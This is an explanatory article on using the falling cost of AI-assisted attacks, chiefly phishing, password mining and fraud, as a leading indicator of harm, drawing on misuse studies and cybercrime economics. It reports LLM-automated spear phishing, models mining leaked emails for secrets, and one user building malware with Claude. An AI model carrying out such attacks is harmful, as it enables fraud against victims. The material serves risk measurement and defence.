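# Tracking the falling cost of AI misuse as a measure of risk

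## What does it mean to measure AI misuse by its cost?

The cost of misuse is the money, time and skill someone must spend to carry out a specified harmful act successfully. Artificial intelligence (AI) is lowering that cost for some acts, including online fraud and computer intrusion, and some researchers propose rating AI models by how far they lower it. Their proposal rests on the economic principle that people tend to do more of something when it gets cheaper. Whether a falling cost can warn of rising harm depends on what counts as a cost and what other obstacles offenders face.

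A phishing message poses as something trustworthy so that its reader will click a link, hand over a password or send money. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, timed themselves preparing personalised messages by hand. They took roughly 34 minutes per person, with about 23 spent looking up the target on the public web and 10 writing the email, though they timed only four targets. Their automated tool, which ran on large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), did both jobs for about four cents. In a test on 101 volunteers, 54% of the people who received a fully automated email clicked its link, the same share as for an email by human experts. The experts wrote one message for their whole group, however, so their 54% is not the click rate for the 34-minute emails.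 Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, later timed only the writing of a message, which took GPT-4, by then an old model, about five seconds.

The size of this fall depends on whose time the machine replaces. At the average American wage that Heiding and colleagues use, $34.55 an hour, 34 minutes of work costs about $19.60, nearly 500 times the automated cost of four cents. At their Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, it costs about $3.10, nearly 80 times as much. But their profit estimates also include one minute of human attention for each automated email and a cent for sending it. These additions, mostly the minute of attention, raise the automated cost to about 63 cents in America and 14 cents in Russia, which shrinks the fall to roughly 30-fold and 20-fold.

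### Spending, prices, losses and ability

All of these figures describe what an attacker spends. People often confuse that with three other quantities.

One measure of cost is the price a criminal seller charges, since many offenders buy tools or services from other criminals instead of building their own. Advertised prices may differ from what buyers pay, and what buyers pay includes the seller's profit. The price can also fall because a competitor enters the market, even if the attack costs as much to carry out as before.

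Cost can also mean damage, the losses that victims and society bear. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), the bureau received 22,364 complaints about AI-related scams in 2025, with losses of $893 million. That is about $40,000 per complaint, though writing a scam message can cost pennies. Complaints are a poor measure of incidence, meaning how often a harmful act happens over a given period, because victims have to notice that AI played a part and report the crime. IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, put losses to investment fraud at $8.6 billion. The bureau could confirm AI's involvement in only $632 million of that and warned that its AI totals may be too low, as iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported.

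Measuring the cost of misuse is different from measuring what a model is able to do. A test of ability records whether a model completes a task, often without regard to cost. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) give an example of the difference in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. They searched half a million emails from the defunct energy company Enron for passwords and other secrets. A language model found over 600 passwords, and more than 95% of what it flagged was genuine. A conventional scanning tool found about half as many, and under 70% of what it flagged was genuine. But the conventional tool cost $1.50 to run, while the cheapest suitable language models cost $60 to $100. By the paper's calculation, using the language model was more profitable only if a password was worth more than 40 cents.

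A model can be capable of an attack that remains uncommon. Profit-seekers will use an attack widely only if enough targets are worth more than its break-even value, the expected gain that just covers the attack's cost. In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues judged that some of the attacks they had demonstrated were still too expensive to run widely, but they expected cheaper models to change that.

### What goes into the cost

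The cost of misuse has at least six parts. The phishing study put figures on four of them.

| Part of the cost | What it covers | Estimate by Heiding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Fees to an AI company, or hardware and electricity | About 4 cents per email |
| Labour | Hours of human work | 34 minutes per target by hand, 1 minute with the tool |
| Skill | Learning a craft, or hiring someone who knows it | 260 hours of an engineer's time to build the tool, about $16,120 |
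| Infrastructure | Accounts, servers, internet addresses | About 1 cent per email |
| Turning the result into money | Moving stolen funds, selling stolen data | None |
| Expected penalty | The chance of punishment multiplied by its severity | None |

The costs in the two empty rows could exceed all the others combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attack carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a punishment the offender would pay $50,000 to avoid. That adds $50 to the expected cost of each attack, more than a thousand times the computing fee. AI might lower this cost too, by removing the need for accomplices who could inform on the offender, but making emails cheaper would not by itself reduce it.

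Skill is hard to express in dollars. Carlini and colleagues assume that attackers can exchange time for money, and acknowledge that this is a simplification. Someone who cannot program and knows nobody to hire may be unable to carry out an attack at any price they can afford. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) mentions a user with limited coding ability whom the company banned for developing malicious software with its model, Claude. A measure that counted only that user's spending would miss most of the change in what they could do.

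Whether a cost is fixed or marginal also matters. A fixed cost stays the same however many attacks follow, while a marginal cost is what one more attack adds. The $16,120 in the table is fixed. Spread over 1,000 emails, it adds $16.12 to each, which cancels most of the saving over American labour and all of the saving over Russian labour. Spread over 100,000 emails, it adds 16 cents to each. This kind of automation therefore favours offenders who work at scale, at least until someone shares or sells the finished tool.

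Fixed costs also help explain which victims attackers choose. Carlini and colleagues point out that finding a flaw in a program with 10,000 users costs less than finding one in a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. If AI lowers the cost of finding flaws, small groups of users lose the protection their obscurity gave them.

### How AI companies charge

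Computing is the cost that AI changes most visibly. Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word, and they charge more for the text the model produces (output) than for the text the customer sends (input). For *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic charges $8 for a million tokens of input and $40 for a million of output, a fifth less than it charged for the previous version.

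The price of a given level of ability has fallen steeply, but tracking only the list price of the best model would miss this. In the measurements by Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues, a GPT-4 message averaged 553 tokens in and 208 out. At the prices they quote, $10 per million tokens in and $30 per million out, that is about 1.2 cents, slightly more than the "under one cent" they report. Text of the same length from Fable 5.2, a far stronger model, would cost about 1.3 cents. List prices at the top of the market also move in both directions, and Anthropic introduced Fable 5 at less than half the price of its earlier Claude Mythos Preview. By contrast, Carlini and colleagues found that by 2025 a small model picked out secrets more precisely than the original GPT-4 had at its launch, for a hundredth of the price.

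Longer jobs call for an AI agent, a model connected to tools so that it can carry out a multi-step task with little human help. In one hacking contest in March 2025, an Anthropic researcher started Claude with a script and went back to moving into a new apartment. Claude solved 19 of the 20 challenges. Agents use many more tokens than a single message does, because each step sends earlier material back through the model. At Fable 5.2's prices, a run with two million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would cost $20. But the company charges only 20 cents per million tokens for text it has kept in temporary storage. If nine-tenths of the input were stored text, the run would cost about $6, excluding any storage charge. Two testers could therefore report very different costs for the same attack because one set up the agent more economically.

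Open-weight models also change the cost of misuse. Anyone can download such a model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, and run the model themselves. They pay for hardware and electricity, or rent them, instead of paying the developer's fees. The developer has no account to close or records to review, so the expected penalty may fall along with the computing cost.

### Cost per success

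Most attacks fail, and failures cost money too. Cost per success is total spending on all attempts, failures included, divided by the number that succeed. For repeated attempts of the same kind it reduces to a short formula:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

The cost per success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, so a $2 attempt that works one time in ten costs $20 per success on average. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, use this formula to compare language models on ordinary tasks such as mathematics problems. They include the cost of hiring a human expert as a baseline and take the cheapest option. The same rule suits misuse, because an AI method that costs more than a competent criminal's time does not lower the cost of the crime. If the success rate is zero, the cost per success is infinite. The AI cost of a task therefore does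 not fall gradually while no model can do it, and one new release may take it from infinite to affordable.

The $20 is an average. An attacker who spends $20 on ten independent attempts still has about a 35% chance of failing every time.

Treating repeated attempts as independent is a strong assumption. A 10% success rate could mean that each of ten targets gives way to a tenth of attempts, or that one target always gives way and the other nine never do, in which case retrying the nine wastes money. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) works through the cases in between. Suppose half of all tasks succeed on 90% of attempts and half on 10%. Trying each task once takes an average of two attempts per success. Allowing a second try after each failure raises the average to about two and a half, because nine in ten of the tasks still unsolved are hard ones. In records of an AI agent repairing software,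 raising the limit from one attempt to four increased the completion rate from 59.7% to 70.0% and the cost per completed task from $0.70 to $1.32. The extra completions from the fourth attempt cost about $10 each. An attacker who wants one particular company has to pay this rising price, while one who will take any victim can move to a new target after each failure and stay close to the first-attempt cost.

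The formula also assumes that success is easy to recognise. This is true of a software test, which either passes or fails, but a person may have to read a stolen file to know whether it has value. If checking costs $1 per attempt, the $20 in the example becomes $30.

The analyst also has to decide what counts as success. At American wages, the automated phishing emails cost 63 cents each. The cost per success is about $1.16 if a click is enough, but closer to $50 if the offender must get paid, assuming that 2.35% of clicks lead to payment. Heiding and colleagues borrowed that rate from legitimate marketing because they had nothing better, and they left out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

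The gap between $1.16 and $50 arises because a click is only a middle stage in an attack chain, which runs from choosing a target to reaching the attacker's goal. A stage that takes a large share of the total cost, or limits how far the attack can grow, is a bottleneck. If writing messages accounts for $20 of a $100 attack, making the writing free lowers the total by only a fifth. For this reason, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) proposes scoring models by the cost they remove across whole attack chains. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues argue that AI has removed the writing bottleneck in phishing, and that the main difficulty is again delivery, such as getting past spam filters. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) offers two possible explanations for a mismatch between phishing benchmarks and what attackers do. The saving may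 be small compared with the other bottlenecks, or the benchmarks may rest on wrong assumptions about what attackers want.

### What a leading indicator must do

A leading indicator is a measure that tends to move before the outcome it is used to predict. Building permits, for example, usually rise before construction does because builders need them to start work. To be a leading indicator of harm, the cost of misuse must move before the harm does, track it reliably, and be measurable in time for someone to act.

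Cost may reveal a risk earlier than counts of victims do. Researchers can estimate the cost of an attack before criminals use it, whereas the FBI published its totals for 2025 in April 2026, about fifteen months after the earliest of those losses. This advantage disappears if criminals try a new method before researchers price it.

It is harder to show that cost is a reliable indicator of harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) treats risk as a combination of the number of actors who would attempt an attack, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a success does. A lower cost most directly affects the number of actors and attempts. Total harm could stay flat if better defences cut the success rate over the same months. An indicator also has to avoid false alarms. The phishing email already cost about four cents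 in 2024, and if delivery now limits phishers, a further fall to one cent would be a poor predictor of harm.

The amount of warning needed depends on what people can still do in response. The company behind a hosted model can restrict or withdraw it after a bad result, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. For an open-weight model, the cost estimate therefore has to be ready before the developer publishes the weights.

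## When does a cheaper attack lead to more attacks?

An attack pays when the probability of success, multiplied by the gain from success, exceeds the cost of trying:

success probability × gain > cost

A lower cost leads to more attacks by making more targets profitable. The size of the increase depends on how many targets become profitable and whether their owners improve their defences in the meantime. This reasoning applies to attackers who want money. Spies, vandals and others with different motives may attack at a loss.

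In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016), then a researcher at Microsoft, explains that the cost of an attack has to include finding suitable victims and turning access into money, and that the gain has to be averaged over all attempts, including failures. He also argues that the cost is never close enough to zero to ignore. If it were, criminals would attack every target continuously, and spam would crowd out all other internet traffic.

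The phishing emails from the previous section show how the condition works. Heiding and colleagues assume that each successful phish brings in $136, an industry estimate. On that assumption, and with their click rate of 54% and payment rate of 2.35%, an automated email earns $1.72 on average and costs 63 cents at American wages, so it makes a profit. An email by a human expert earns about the same but takes half an hour, which costs about $17 in America and $2.75 in Russia, so without AI, phishing loses money in both places.

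The result is fragile, however. If only 0.6% of clicks led to payment, the lowest rate that Heiding and colleagues consider, an automated email would bring in 44 cents, which is less than its cost in America but more than its cost in Russia. The profit also has to cover the time spent turning clicks into money. An American offender would lose the whole profit after about three and a half minutes of work per click, and a Russian one after about half an hour. Finally, the offender has to recover the $16,120 cost of developing the tool. At Russian wages, that requires emailing 10,213 people at the middle payment rate, 2,859 at the highest and 54,123 at the lowest.

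### Why most possible attacks never happen

Most internet users come to no obvious harm in a given year, even though many neglect basic precautions. Florêncio and Herley try to explain this in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). The saying that a defence is only as strong as its weakest link fits the case where a determined attacker has singled out one victim. Someone who attacks a whole population faces the combined efforts of all its members, and has to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of a person's dog may occasionally get an attacker into that person's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

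AI could change that calculation. Suppose the dog's name would open an account for one person in 10,000 (an invented figure), so a million people would yield 100 accounts. Researching a million people by hand, at Heiding and colleagues' pace and Russian wages, would cost $2.1 million, or about $21,000 per account. With AI, at four cents per person, it would cost $40,000, or $400 per account. Few accounts would be worth $21,000 to a thief, but many might be worth $400 if the thief could get the money out.

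Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, divides attacks by how their costs grow. A scalable attack, such as spam, costs little more against two million people than against one million. A targeted attack takes some effort for every victim, so doubling the number of victims doubles the cost. Herley compares the two using a real spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, the same budget would have paid for an hour of minimum-wage work on each of 386 people. In one experiment, 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72% for a personalised one, but that 4.5-fold improvement cannot make up for reaching 900,000 times fewer people.

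A targeted attacker therefore needs victims who are worth far more than average and a way to recognise them. Wealth fits both requirements fairly well, since a few people hold much of it and it often shows. This concentration also protects everyone else from targeted attacks, because fewer than 2% of Americans have more than the average wealth and an attacker does best to ignore the rest.

Recognising good victims is hard. In one of Herley's examples from 2016, an attack would work on only one person in 10,000, but one attempt in 20 must succeed for the attacker to make a profit. The attacker therefore has to find a visible trait that is 500 times as common among suitable victims as among everyone else. By comparison, a mammogram is only about 14 times as likely to come back positive for a woman with breast cancer as for a woman without it. If the attack became ten times cheaper, one success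 in 200 would be enough, and the trait would need to be only 50 times as common among suitable victims. At one five-hundredth of the original cost, the attacker could stop choosing victims and attack everyone.

Fixed costs hold back mass attackers as well. Allodi and Massacci model criminals who must pay a large initial cost to turn a software flaw into a working attack. The model predicts that they will use only one flaw per version of a program, prefer simple flaws and be slow to adopt new ones. All three predictions matched a large dataset of real attacks.

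### Targeted attacks at scale

Carlini and colleagues put these pieces into a simple model of what an attack is worth:

value = (profit per victim × number of people affected) − cost of developing the attack

They argue that attackers have had to choose between breadth and depth. An attacker could treat millions of victims in the same crude way, for instance by encrypting everyone's files and demanding a ransom, or spend heavily on one rich victim, such as a bank. Tailoring an attack to each of a million people would raise the profit per victim, but nobody could afford the labour. A language model can do some of that work, such as reading a victim's files to find what is worth most. Its mistakes matter less to a criminal than to most businesses, because an attacker who fails an extra tenth of the time loses only a tenth of the revenue.

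AI does not make these attacks scalable in Herley's strict sense. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), a study of AI-run marketplace scams, points out that the scammer still pays for tokens in every conversation. The cost still rises with the number of victims, but much more slowly. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues found that writing a personalised message costs 0.2 to 0.4 cents with the cheaper models they tested. In the spam campaign Herley discusses, each email earned about 0.0008 cents, so even if personalisation had raised earnings 4.5-fold, it would have justified spending less than 0.003 cents more per email. AI personalisation would have been about a hundred times too expensive for those spammers. But it is still far cheaper than an hour of human attention, which cost $7.25, so it newly exposes people who are worth more than a fraction of a cent to a criminal but less than an hour's wages.

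*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes this as a weaker trade-off between the volume of attacks and their quality. Smaller companies may be affected most. According to *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026), automated campaigns can now approach them with a credible, specific story even if no single company is a valuable target. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) predicts the same for extortion, where gangs have favoured large victims.

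Carlini and colleagues' test on the Enron emails shows how to calculate a break-even value from measured costs. At 2025 prices, the language model cost $60 to $100, or 10 to 17 cents for each password it found. That average is misleading because the conventional tool would have found about half as many passwords for $1.50. The extra cost should be compared with the extra passwords found, which is why the paper's break-even value is as high as 40 cents per password. For credit card numbers it is $4.48, because the model found fewer additional ones. The calculation also leaves out the work of discarding false finds. This omission favors the conventional tool, which produced far more false finds than the model.

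These thresholds will have changed since. If a model did the same work at a tenth of the price, the threshold would fall to about 3 cents per password. But the emails date from 2002 or earlier, when people emailed each other passwords more often. If a modern mailbox held a tenth as many passwords, the threshold would be ten times higher.

Other attacks in the paper were further from being profitable. Only one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could reliably work out from an employee's emails that he was having an affair. Running it on the emails of all 150 employees would have cost several thousand dollars, which a blackmailer would have had to recover from the one affair it found. In another test, the researchers spent $270 to have a model search 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users, for security flaws. It flagged 54 extensions, of which 19 had a real flaw, and three of those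 flaws were serious. That is $90 per serious flaw, not including the cost of checking the flagged extensions or building an attack. Carlini and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be profitable, since even companies with millions of users offer an average reward of only $501 for reports of this kind of flaw.

### How many targets a lower cost adds

The effect of a fall in cost depends on how many targets lie just below the old break-even value. As an illustration, suppose that the expected gain from each target follows a power law, a pattern in which a few very large values accompany a great many small ones. The number of targets worth more than some amount v is then

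number of targets = K × v^(−a)

where K is a constant and the exponent a describes how quickly targets multiply as their value falls. If the cost of an attack falls tenfold, so does the break-even value, and the number of profitable targets grows by a factor of 10^a.

The total value of profitable targets grows more slowly than their number, because every newly profitable target is worth less than any of the old ones. The table's last column assumes the richest target is worth 1,000 times the old break-even value.

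| Exponent a | Growth in the number of profitable targets | Growth in their total value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 1.02 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1.33 times |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times |

In the middle row, where the exponent is 1, targets worth 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and 100 to 1,000 times the old break-even value form three bands of equal total value. The cheaper attack adds a fourth band of the same value, so the total rises by a third while the number of targets rises tenfold. With an exponent of 0.5, a few rich targets hold nearly all the value, and they were already worth attacking. With an exponent of 1.5, small targets hold more of the value. A forecaster who knows that the cost fell tenfold but doesn't know the exponent could misjudge the number of new targets by a factor of ten.

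Damage grows in line with the last column if victims' losses are proportional to attackers' gains, but often they are not. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers, caused more than $4 billion in economic losses and brought in about $250,000 in ransom (Murphy and Stone, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, 2025). If small victims lose more than large ones for every dollar the attacker gains, damage will grow faster than the figures in the last column.

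The number of profitable targets is also only an upper limit on the number of attacks. Criminals may be slow to adopt a profitable method, and there are only so many criminals. Herley calculates that even with two million attackers, there would be 1,000 internet users for each one. Competition can reduce the gain from an attack. When mass attackers steal more bank passwords than anyone can use, the value of each password drops.

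### When only part of the cost falls

Suppose that one part of an attack costs $100 and everything else costs $50. AI then cuts the cost of the first part to $1. That part is now 100 times cheaper, but the cost of the whole attack falls only from $150 to $51, or about threefold. With an exponent of 1, the number of profitable targets would also grow about threefold, not a hundredfold. Cutting the first part further, from $1 to a cent, would lower the total cost by less than 2%.

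In theft from bank accounts, the cost of moving the money often stays the same even when other costs fall. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit money mules, who receive a transfer and send the money on in a form that nobody can reverse. According to Herley, thieves can use each mule for only one or two transfers, so the supply of mules limits theft more than the supply of passwords does. A cheaper way to steal passwords would mostly add to the stolen passwords that thieves already have and cannot use.

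Criminals may have more to gain in romance-baiting scams, where they win a victim's trust through long online conversations before taking money. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports that about 87% of the workforce behind these scams conducts repetitive, scripted text conversations that a language model could take over. If every worker cost the same and the model cost nothing, labour costs would fall almost eightfold, but no further while people still had to do the other 13% of the work. Many of the workers are coerced, so the savings may come less from wages than from recruiting, training and managing them.

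### How defenders respond

Defenders can lower the success probability while the cost is falling. Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, rearrange the profit condition to show how good a defence has to be. Attacks on a defended target stop paying when

probability that the defence works > 1 − cost ÷ gain

If an attack costs $20 to attempt and brings in $100 if it succeeds, a defence that stops more than 80% of attempts makes it unprofitable. If the cost falls to $2, the defence has to stop more than 98%. To offset a tenfold fall in cost, defenders have to cut the share of attempts that get through to a tenth of what it was.

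For the phishing emails, this standard is hard to meet but not out of reach. At Russian wages, an automated email costs 14 cents against expected earnings of $1.72, so a filter has to stop about 92% of them. If the offender stops checking each email, the cost drops to 5 cents and the filter has to stop 97.1%. Heiding and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a phishing detector, and it recognised 97.25% of 363 phishing emails, just enough to meet the standard. It misclassified none of the legitimate emails, but there were only 18. Attackers can also adapt. The researchers reworded one test message until every email program they tried accepted it.

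Some defences work no matter how cheap the attack becomes. In one test by Carlini and colleagues, a model filled in a $500 transfer on a bank's website for about $3. The real bank asks customers for a second confirmation before paying a new recipient, which would have stopped the transfer.

Layers of defence are especially powerful in the model by Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*. Suppose that an attack has to get past n independent defences, each of which fails with probability p. A single attempt succeeds with probability p^n, and the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

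1 − (1 − p^n)^N

If N attempts each face n independent defences, and each defence fails with probability p, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is roughly N × p^n when that chance is small. With ten defences that each fail 43% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is about one in a thousand. Three more defences of the same quality would offset a twelvefold increase in attempts.

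Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that a defence stays broken once they have beaten it. Defenders then have to catch them before they break the last defence. In one example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences. Each defence takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and each attempt carries a 5% chance of detection. The chance that any attacker gets through all 15 is just under 5%. If the defences took twice as many attempts to break, that chance would fall to about one in 100 million.

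These results depend on many defences that fail independently, and Lohn acknowledges that some services exposed to the internet have only a few. With two defences that each let through 43% of attempts, a single attempt succeeds 18% of the time, and ten independent attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success.

Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, is less hopeful about spending on defence, because attackers direct their own AI at whatever defences they meet, and each unit of defensive effort achieves less as they adapt. A company that strengthens its defences may also just divert attackers to a less protected one. Sharing information about attacks would help everyone, but companies invest too little in it because most of the benefit goes to others. Bono supports these last two points with general economic reasoning and does not derive them formally from the paper's model.

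### Poorly defended organisations

Cheaper attacks are most likely to cause more harm where nobody improves the defences. Murphy and Stone describe a large group of "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have too few security staff and have escaped attack mainly because attackers had little reason to target them. They cite British government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor login, and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the previous year.

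Such neglect can be rational. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) finds that a defender of an AI system may do best not to deter attacks when deterrence costs more than the expected loss. Murphy and Stone add that a company that leaks its customers' data rarely pays for all the harm, so it has less reason to prevent a leak than society does.

Murphy and Stone name several things that have kept attacks on these organisations rare: attacks needed people at many stages, trained attackers were scarce, and some feared arrest. AI could weaken all of these protections. It could reduce the fear of arrest by removing the habits and reused tools that help investigators identify a culprit. One objection is that attackers hold back for a different reason, to avoid provoking governments, and will continue to do so. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint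 becomes harder to coordinate as more people become able to attack, and that attackers cannot predict how much damage they will do.

Slow repairs make the problem worse. WannaCry exploited a flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. Equifax, an American credit agency, learned of a critical flaw in March 2017 and fixed most of its systems within days, but it missed an old one. Attackers got in that May and took records on about 148 million Americans before the company noticed at the end of July. An audit years earlier had recommended that Equifax automate its updates and keep a complete inventory of its systems. Smaller developers may do no better. When Carlini and colleagues reported flaws in browser extensions, only one developer replied. Companies tend to raise security spending sharply after a successful attack, so a sudden fall in the cost of attacks could bring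 a wave of successful ones before defences catch up.

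## How do researchers measure cybercrime as a business?

Criminals don't publish their costs, success rates or earnings. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues note in *Spamalytics* (2008), for example, that spammers don't file quarterly financial reports. Researchers therefore either ask victims or find ways to observe criminals at work.

| Method | What it can measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Victim surveys | How common a crime is, including crimes nobody reported | Attackers' costs, and rare but very large losses |
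| Police reports | Losses of the people who complained | Most victims, who never report |
| Infiltration of criminal operations | Success rates at each stage | Every group except the one infiltrated |
| Test purchases | Who takes the payment and ships the goods | How many other customers there are |
| Payment tracing | Money reaching known criminal accounts | Unknown accounts and other ways of paying |
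| Leaked or seized records | Costs and income from the criminals' side | Groups whose records never come to light |

Criminals' own records are rare but give the fullest picture. For *The Underground Economy of Spam*, researchers gained access to many of the servers that controlled Cutwail, a large botnet (a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely). With the records on those servers, they could estimate what a spam campaign cost to run.

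The choice of method can greatly change the estimate. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the non-profit research organisation GovAI, estimates in two ways the income of scam compounds, where gangs force trafficked people to defraud strangers online. The first method uses the monthly quotas that people who escaped had described, which were $25,000 to $50,000 per worker. Across 370,000 to 500,000 workers, these come to between $111 billion and $300 billion a year. The second method uses the ransoms and sale prices that gangs set for workers, assuming that a gang would not give up a worker for less than it expected that person to earn. This gives between $0.7 billion and $35 billion a year. The quotas may be threats that few workers meet, and the second method relies on a guess that workers stay for about a year. Lukosiute and colleagues suspect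 that the true figure lies between the two ranges.

### How many spam emails led to a sale

*Spamalytics* is the source of the spam campaign that Herley compared with targeted attacks. Kanich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a botnet whose operators relayed orders to infected computers through other infected computers. The researchers ran eight relays of their own and changed the links in some of the spam orders passing through, so that people who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised website. The researchers argued that this could only reduce harm, since Storm would have sent those people the emails anyway.

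One of the copies imitated an online pharmacy. When a visitor tried to check out, the site returned an error message and the researchers counted a sale. They also filtered out visits from automated security tools, which made up most of the traffic. Over 26 days in the spring of 2008, they recorded the following:

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Emails assigned for sending | 347,590,389 | |
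| Emails that a mail server accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | About 1 in 4 |
| Visits to the pharmacy site | 10,522 | About 1 in 7,900 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | About 1 in 376 |

The 28 shopping baskets were worth $2,731.88, or about $98 each. The true income could have been lower, because the researchers could not check whether the buyers would have completed their payments. The number of sales was also small enough that an identical campaign could easily have produced anything from 19 to 40 by chance alone.

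The eight relays handled only about 1.5% of Storm's infected computers. At that rate across the whole botnet, the pharmacy campaign would have brought in about $7,000 a day, and roughly $3.5 million a year if it had never paused. An IBM security researcher had told the press that Storm's spam earned "millions and millions of dollars every day".

At the going rate of just under $80 per million emails, sending 350 million would have cost more than $25,000, about ten times the value of the sales. The spammer would also have had to share the sales with the pharmacy, probably about equally. Kanich and colleagues calculated that hired delivery would have had to be 20 times cheaper to be worthwhile. Because Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway, they concluded that the botnet's operators were probably sending it on their own behalf. In that case, their main cost was maintaining the software, perhaps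 the wages of two or three good programmers.

An analyst who treated the market price as the cost of misuse would have concluded that this campaign could not exist. Even an accurate price would have been misleading, because the people running the campaign were not paying it. The next section covers other problems with asking prices.

### Following the money to the bank

Several of the same researchers then traced the rest of the business in *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011). They collected nearly a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010, used software to visit the advertised sites, and sorted the sites by who ran them. Among sites selling medicines, imitation luxury products or pirated software, 69,002 web domains belonged to just 45 sales organisations. The spammers were mostly freelance advertisers who earned a commission of 30%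 to 50%, while the organisations handled payment and delivery.

Levchenko and colleagues also attempted 120 purchases, using a different prepaid card for each so that they could see which bank received the money. Of these, 76 were authorised and 56 went through completely. Only 13 banks appeared in the records. The researchers combined the purchases with the volume of spam for each organisation and found that three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in their study. That figure reflects advertising rather than sales, so an organisation that sent a lot of spam and sold little would count for more than it should.

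Other parts of the business were concentrated too. One company had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains. Still, a spammer could replace a domain for less than a dollar and choose among thousands of hosting companies. But a new bank account for card payments took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks would knowingly take such customers. In the four months after the study, many organisations kept the same bank. Those that switched mostly moved to another bank already on the list, and only one new bank appeared. Levchenko and colleagues therefore judged payment to be the weakest point in the business, and proposed that Western banks refuse certain card transactions with the banks involved.

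The banks were apparently willing to process whatever came in, so this does not prove that payment was limiting sales at the time. Payment became a constraint when card companies put pressure on the banks. In a later lecture, Paxson, a co-author of both studies, quotes a seller who complained about Visa and reckoned that some programmes were lucky to get half of their payments through. If half of all payments fail, income falls by half, however little the emails cost.

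The bottleneck may therefore be far from the stage that gets cheaper. A measure that tracked only the cost of writing and sending spam would have missed the importance of the banks and the effect of the crackdown. Any measure would also need regular revision, because criminals can work around obstacles. For example, a scammer who persuades victims to pay in cryptocurrency does not need a bank that accepts card payments.

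### Counting the damage

Criminals' income is only part of what cybercrime costs everyone else. The breach at the credit agency Equifax, described in the previous section, led to spending that gave the attackers no income. *Who Pays?*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, reports that the company spent $221.5 million on short-term costs, $575 million to $700 million on legal settlements and at least $1 billion on court-ordered security improvements.

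To keep such costs apart, Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, distinguished direct costs, indirect costs and the cost of defence. They also separated crimes by how much they owe to the internet. Traditional crimes such as tax and welfare fraud count as "cyber" only because people now file the paperwork online. Transitional crimes existed before but work differently on the internet. A further group consists of crimes that are new with it. Clayton (2020), one of the co-authors, gives rounded figures in a conference talk:

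| Type of cost | Rough cost per person |
|---|---|
| Tax and welfare fraud | Hundreds of dollars |
| Fraud that has moved online, such as bank fraud | Tens of dollars |
| Cybercrime in the narrow sense | 10 cents |
| Defence | About $100 |

On these figures, society spent about a thousand times as much on defence as it lost to purely digital crime. Much of the damage from cheaper attacks could therefore come from the precautions people take against them, even if few attacks succeed.

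The researchers repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) and, in Clayton's words, got "pretty much the same result". In the seven years between the studies, smartphones had replaced PCs as most consumers' main device and many services had moved to the cloud. The team's summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), adds that surveys in several countries had confirmed their earlier guess that cybercrime makes up about half of all crime. The broad pattern of losses can evidently stay the same despite large changes in technology, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that AI must change it.

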